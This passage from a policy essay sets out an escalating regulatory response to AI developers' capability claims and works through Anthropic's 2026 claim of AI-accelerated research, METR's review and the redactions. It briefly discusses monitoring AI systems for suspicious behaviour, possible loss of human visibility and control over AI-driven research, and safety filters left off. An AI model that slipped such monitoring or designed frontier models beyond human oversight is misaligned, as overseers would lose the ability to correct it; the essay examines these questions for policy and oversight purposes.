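| Step | What officials do | What triggers it | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Ask for the records behind the claim | A specific claim of a dangerous capability, whoever makes it | After 30 days; if the developer hasn't answered, inspection follows |
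| Inspection | Send an outside evaluator to test the model or read internal records | Answers that leave the claim in doubt | When the evaluator reports, or after 60 days |
| Conditions | Require monitoring, checks on customers or a repaired safeguard | A positive test result, or a serious incident | After 90 days, unless a new test supports renewal |
| Restriction | Stop a release, a use or a training run | A second independent positive result, or harm under way | After 30 days, unless officials publish reasons to renew |

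Asking questions takes little effort, so officials should do it even for claims they think are probably hype. The SEC's staff skipped this step with Madoff. Disclosure laws in California, New York and the EU already require developers to disclose some of the relevant records.

Each later step has to justify its extra cost over the one before it. Suppose that conditions cost 20 and avert 100, as before, while a restriction costs 150 and averts 300. Taken alone, the restriction has a threshold of 50%, so an official at 57% after one positive test might impose it. But conditions would bring a net gain of 37 at that point, and the restriction only 21. Moving from conditions to a restriction costs another 130 and averts another 200, so the official should do it only above

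130/200 = 65%

A second positive result from an independent, equally accurate evaluation would raise the estimate from 57% to about 91%, well past that threshold. A second positive result from the same evaluator using the same method would raise it by much less, because both tests could share a mistake.

A short restriction is less burdensome than a long one, but it usually averts less harm too, so it can't be justified with weaker evidence. Its advantage is that officials can finish a test while the restriction is in force. An expiry date then forces them to look at the result, which the swine flu officials failed to do between March and October. Developers also replace models so often that an order about one model can soon become pointless.

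Officials sometimes have to skip steps. If a model is already attacking hospitals, they should not have to wait 30 days for a reply to a letter. The Commerce Department may have thought it faced such an emergency in June, but it could have set an end date and told Anthropic what to repair. The attorneys general made a narrower demand in August, that OpenAI stop one kind of testing, and made the end of that demand depend on what the company could show them.

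No single US agency has the power to take every step in this escalating response, so the agencies would have to agree in advance on who acts after a positive test. Otherwise, each could leave the next step to another.

### Precaution, resilience and entrenchment

Supporters of precaution think this ladder is too slow for the worst dangers. The 1992 Rio Declaration holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The rule partly addresses this concern, because the threshold falls as the potential harm grows. If the harm were 1,000,000 instead of 500, a measure that cost 20 and averted a fifth of it would be worth taking at a probability of one in 10,000.

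But a developer could then exploit the rule to obtain almost any measure by describing a bigger disaster. Officials can limit this by asking how much of the harm the measure would avert. If restricting one developer only delays the danger until a rival catches up, and averts a thousandth of the harm, the threshold rises to 2%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that precaution can't settle such cases by itself, because regulation also creates risks. For example, foreign defenders lost access to Mythos.

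The case for precaution is strongest when a step can't be reversed. Officials can lift a restriction next month, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Officials should therefore accept weaker evidence for delaying the release of a downloadable model than for interrupting a service that the developer could switch off later.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast its effects appear will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

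The rule gives a reason to like resilience, which is that it often pays off even if the developer was exaggerating. Suppose that helping hospitals to repair their computer systems costs 20. It averts 60 if the claim about a hacking model is true, and 15 if it is false, because ordinary criminals attack hospitals too. It is worth doing when

60p + 15(1 − p) > 20

or when p is above about 11%. The official at 14% who had to wait before imposing the first measure can start this one immediately. Hugging Face's experience supports the argument, since the victim's own security staff ended the attack before OpenAI had understood it.

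Resilience works less well when the harm is new or spreads faster than people can repair the damage. It also depends on warnings. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with selected organisations, helped because its members learned about the danger before attackers had similar tools. Officials who prefer resilience still need to know which claims are true so they can decide which systems to protect first.

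The third objection, which Sacks made to Anthropic's warnings, is that rules based on them will protect the leading companies from competition. *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that critics said the June export controls amounted to licensing, which the president's order had ruled out ten days earlier.

The partial reopening in June shows how this can happen without anybody planning it. Chatham House noted that the "trusted" companies and agencies that regained access first were all large and all American. A startup competing with one of them had to wait longer for the model, although nobody had found that the startup was less careful.

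Officials should count lost competition as part of C, even when the warning is true. If lost competition adds 10 to the cost of the measure in the first example, the threshold rises from 20% to 30%. Officials can also base the trigger on what a model can do rather than who made it, and end the rule when a cheaper safeguard becomes available.

The early steps of the ladder are fairly safe in this respect, because questions and inspections fall on the company that made the claim. Governments could pay for the inspections, which would spare small developers the cost and keep companies from choosing their own inspectors.

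## A full example: Anthropic's claim of accelerated AI research in 2026

Anthropic said publicly several times in 2026 that AI was speeding up its research. It changed the wording of this claim over three months, and METR examined the internal records behind it, so an official can apply every step, from labelling to response, to the claim.

### The threshold and five documents

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a capability threshold for AI that automates research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company could cross it by building a model able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote in November that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to this.

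Anthropic could also cross the threshold if its models improved as much in one year as they would have in two at the baseline pace. It considers two baselines: the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI was helping much. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling that came only from hiring people or buying chips would not count. The trend must also seem likely to bring even faster progress if it continues.

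The policy lets Anthropic act on a forecast, because the threshold applies once the company can "observe or expect" the doubling. Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research that produced it is done, so a company that waited for them would act late.

Five documents show how Anthropic's account of its pace changed between August and November.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position | Label |
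| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 14 | Risk report, covering the period to July 15 | AI was making its research significantly faster, by less than a factor of 2 | Present fact, though an estimate |
| October 26 | S-1 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards | Hypothetical risk |
| November 2 | First amendment to the S-1 | It had failed to notice one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold | Present fact and forecast |
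| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | That model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" | Opinion |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the S-1 | It had met the threshold, judging by future models and its overall rate of progress | Present fact (it made the decision) and forecast |

Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true. Anthropic assessed one model in the system card and the direction of its research in the filing. In the same way, a factory manager could say that no machine now on the floor doubles output but that the machines on order will.

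However, Anthropic had also told investors in the first amendment that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It deleted that sentence on November 10, the day after it reached the same conclusion about its newest model in the system card. An investor who read only the final filing would not have learned this.

The labels also show that the November 10 claim is harder to check than the August one. An auditor with the company's records could test whether research had sped up less than twofold by July. The November claim depends on models that did not exist yet, and Anthropic did not name them, say how much acceleration it expected, or give a date.

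Even careful readers can mistake the threshold for recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, treats the threshold as Anthropic's definition of the term, and its headline means that recursive self-improvement is close at hand. But a company can double its pace of research without recursive self-improvement, because people may still be choosing every experiment.

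### Legal weight

Anthropic made its least checkable claim in its registration statement, where a mistake could cost it the most. Share buyers who sue over the statement needn't prove intent to deceive, and its forecasts lack statutory protection. The courts would probably treat the November 10 determination as an opinion, which is misleading if the company had no proper basis for it. An official can therefore infer that Anthropic's lawyers thought it had a proper basis.

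These lawsuits depend on the wording in force when the registration took effect, so buyers can't rely on the October 26 version. California courts have also let investors sue over risk factors that present a past event as only a possibility. Anthropic therefore had a reason to correct its warning about late recognition before the sale, and on November 2 it added that late recognition had already happened.

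That correction is the most informative change in the filings. It shows that Anthropic had missed at least one significant acceleration and knew this by November 2, but not which one, how long the company took to notice, or whether it knew when it filed the first version a week earlier.

The August risk report came from a private company and was not an offer of shares, so investors suing over it would have had to prove scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk probably applies more easily to this kind of report.

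### Incentives in both directions

Anthropic had reasons to exaggerate its acceleration. Mowshowitz described the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", so evidence that AI was improving AI made the shares more attractive. The pressure was weaker in some respects than at other companies. Mowshowitz read the filing as showing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it didn't need the offering to pay immediate bills. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside investors can't vote them out for slowing down.

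The company also had reasons to play down its acceleration. Crossing the threshold would draw attention from governments, one of which had already cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, and would require the company to explain what it was doing about the danger.

The August report is the best evidence of which motive was stronger. METR compared the public and private versions and thought the public one understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

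A reader of "less than a factor of 2" could reasonably have imagined 1.3. The phrase was probably accurate, because most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company could plausibly have crossed it earlier, while agreeing that catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

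So the published figure erred towards understatement. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have published 1.97, or rounded it up. Officials should be suspicious of any figure that falls just short of a threshold at which the developer's own rules change, as a tax inspector would be of incomes just below the next band.

By November, Anthropic's incentives had changed. Its shares were about to go on sale, a false registration statement would be expensive, and METR was about to publish. Anthropic must have seen METR's assessment before November 5, because the company had redacted parts of it. The assessment may therefore have prompted the amendments of November 2 and 10, or Anthropic may have reached the same view from its own data. The filings don't show which happened, but dated internal emails would.

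Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that wanted publicity for crossing the threshold would be unlikely to disclose it only in an amendment to a risk factor. However, the amendment did reach the investors who were about to buy shares.

The filing's warnings raise a similar question. Anthropic warned that it "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where people might struggle to understand and control them. According to IT之家, Anthropic also warned in the November 2 version that models might improve faster than it could develop and check its safety measures, and said it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that became possible.

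Mowshowitz thought the original filing played the danger down "quite a lot". He objected that it only briefly mentioned the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, and that it treated making AI behave as intended as a mostly routine problem. IT之家 noted that sceptics would read the same filing as promotion. Both criticisms can be fair, since a company might describe its technology as powerful and its dangers as manageable. An official should therefore not treat the filing's mild tone as evidence that the danger is small, and should compare the filing with what Amodei writes outside the share offering.

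### Costs

Declaring that it had met the threshold required little of Anthropic on the day. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Under the policy, it plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. These measures would cost money for as long as they ran, and an inspector could check whether they were running.

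Anthropic recommended more demanding measures for the whole industry but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". So crossing the threshold commits the company to its own plans but not to the steps that would hurt it most against rivals. The six-week delay to its next model, which it announced after the shares began trading, also set the company back, though perhaps only slightly.

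Giving METR access was a better signal, because an exaggerating company would have risked exposure. Anthropic also accepted publication of a finding that its own August report had understated the facts. But it limited its risk of exposure by keeping the right to remove evidence, and it could decline individual requests for data.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. The result would have given officials good evidence of the company's priorities, because computing power is scarce. Anthropic may have had a good reason for dropping the check, such as the difficulty of deciding which work counts as safety.

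Anthropic made other admissions in the August report that it could have avoided. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month failure, from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful for how much alarming material Anthropic revealed, provided that it wasn't omitting the worst of it. These admissions make it less likely that Anthropic deliberately concealed the 1.97 figure, but they concern chemical and biological weapons, where the company had different motives.

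### The record

Anthropic's earlier estimates of its own acceleration were low. It put the speedup well below twofold in April, below twofold in August, and at least 1.5-fold in September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports an estimate of about 1.7 from a later system card, for a Haiku model, and notes that adding newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. The estimates may have risen because the pace did, so an official can't assume each earlier one was wrong.

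The quality of Anthropic's evidence has been uneven. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR accepted this conclusion because of evidence that appeared later, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic reported such an acceleration in November.

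According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating of automated research risk at "low" in August, but with noticeably less confidence because its best tests had saturated. Models scored so highly on them that the tests could no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

Outside experts did no better. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa had used in July, expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions Anthropic's fourfold figure and offers a guess of about 1.55 times instead. It estimates that a fourfold gain in staff productivity would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. An official who heavily discounted Anthropic's claims and relied on outside experts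 would have been further from METR's later estimate than one who took the August report literally.

This record supports moderate trust in what Anthropic says about its own pace and little trust in anyone's forecast of that pace. It can't show whether the November 10 forecast is right, because it consists of estimates of the pace at the time, not of what future models would do.

### The evidence METR obtained

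METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They saw scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so they relied on Anthropic's measurements.

Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. AP (2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

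METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The estimates vary a good deal.

| Measurement | Pace compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
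| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 comes from changing other assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed across the tasks. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

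METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case Anthropic's own trend is the better guide. Which explanation is right matters for the threshold because the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress before AI was helping much. An unusually slow starting period would make a doubling too easy to reach.

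Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The 1.9 figure is strictly below 2, but the uncertainty is too large for the difference to be meaningful.

#### How much of it is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and described this as substantially uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the extra speed is 0.9, and AI's share of it is

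0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.7

so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. That would satisfy the policy's condition that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. In August, Anthropic had also written that it was fairly confident other factors had caused the 2025 speedup, but it believed its models were a key reason the faster pace had lasted. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

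*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's page of short posts, suggests that Anthropic's models may instead have improved faster because of a change in training that OpenAI had made a year earlier. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. Nobody credited AI assistants for that jump, since they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores show a similar jump in late 2025.

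This explanation fits the public scores well. If it is right, the pace should settle at a new constant level, as OpenAI's did, whereas help from AI should make the pace keep rising as the models improve. One year of scores is not enough to tell which is happening. METR's reasons for crediting AI are mostly in the evidence that Anthropic removed.

Another possibility is that the larger Mythos models gave a one-time boost. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's chart in several ways. METR's evidence ruled out a jump with no change in slope, but a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well. On that reading, Anthropic's research sped up, but by less than the main estimate.

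#### The twelvefold estimate

In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, staff said on average that the most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work in October. METR treated the result as very loose evidence, but it still needs explaining because a twelvefold gain seems incompatible with a doubling.

Cotra showed how both could be true. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. In a simple version of her argument, each supplied half of the old pace. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total:

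(1 + 3) / 2 = 2

Improving the methods takes researchers' time and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of researchers' speed, so tripling that progress requires researchers to work nine times as fast. Cotra's range was about four to nine times, which she then raised to roughly ten because researchers find the easy improvements first and must work harder to keep up the pace.

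The match with the staff's answer is weak support. In the poll Anthropic published in June, staff gave a much lower figure, fourfold, and developers in METR's earlier trial misjudged even whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down. Kwa calculated a gain of about 2.8-fold from the June code figures. In the same simple model, that would speed up methods by about 1.7 times and overall progress by only about 1.3 times. Either AI became far more useful within a few months, or one of these estimates is badly wrong.

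#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

The redactions removed key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in methods, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Because the November 10 determination relied on future models, the forecasts are the evidence an official most needs. METR warned that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, so access to it might not settle the matter.

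METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR added that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Neither fact is a reason to reject its findings, but an official would want a second evaluator that isn't seeking further access from Anthropic.

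*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of publicly available models. These tests are separate from Anthropic's internal measurements and also point to rapid improvement, though METR warned that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

### Choosing a response

By this stage the official has good evidence that Anthropic's research has sped up, fair evidence that AI is the main reason, and weak evidence about what happens next. Some invented probabilities show what follows. Suppose the official put the chance that AI had roughly doubled the pace at 30% before METR reported. Suppose also that METR would reach its conclusion 80% of the time if that were true, and 25% of the time if it were false, because its data came from the company. The estimate then rises to

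0.24 / (0.24 + 0.175) ≈ 58%

Faster research is not itself a harm. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Staff told METR only of "signs of life". If the official thinks there is an even chance that a doubled pace would lead to the harm a measure guards against, the combined probability of the doubled pace and that harm is about 29%.

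That is enough to justify conditions, which needed 20% in the earlier example, but well short of the 65% needed for a restriction. The natural condition would require Anthropic to carry out the monitoring it already plans and have an outside evaluator confirm that it works. This would add little to the company's burden if it intends to follow its policy. Halting its training would be much harder to justify now, since rivals may be accelerating too and a halt at one company might avert little of the danger.

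The estimate could change quickly. Cotra argued that if the acceleration compounds, which is a large assumption, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part of the case that outsiders would most want to test before accepting or dismissing Cotra's forecast.

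If models are improving twice as fast, officials also have less time to respond. Models would improve as much during a 60-day inspection as they used to in 120 days. METR's work took eleven weeks, which would equal about five months of progress at the old pace, so its findings would already have been going out of date when it published them. Officials should use new measurements, not the November report, to decide whether to renew any condition.

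A letter asking for the redacted material has already failed. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, but a regulator bound to secrecy would be better suited to read the material.

### Questions for Anthropic

An official could begin with these questions, asking for documents with dates as well as answers:

- Which earlier acceleration did you fail to notice, when did it begin, and when did you find out?
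- When did staff first propose the amendments of November 2 and 10, and had they read METR's draft by then?
- Why did you delete the sentence saying that you had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold?
- Which future models does your determination depend on, how much acceleration do you expect from each, and by when?
- What baseline did you use, and would you still have met the threshold using the trend for all developers?
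- How much of the speedup since October 2025 do you attribute to reinforcement learning, larger models, hiring and help from AI, and what evidence separates them?
- How do you divide computing power between capabilities and safety, and why did you drop METR's check of this?
- Which of the measures in your policy were running on November 10, and which have you started since?
- Who outside the company has read the unredacted forecasts, and will you show them to an official who must keep them secret?
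- What result would make you withdraw the determination, and what result would make you stop training?
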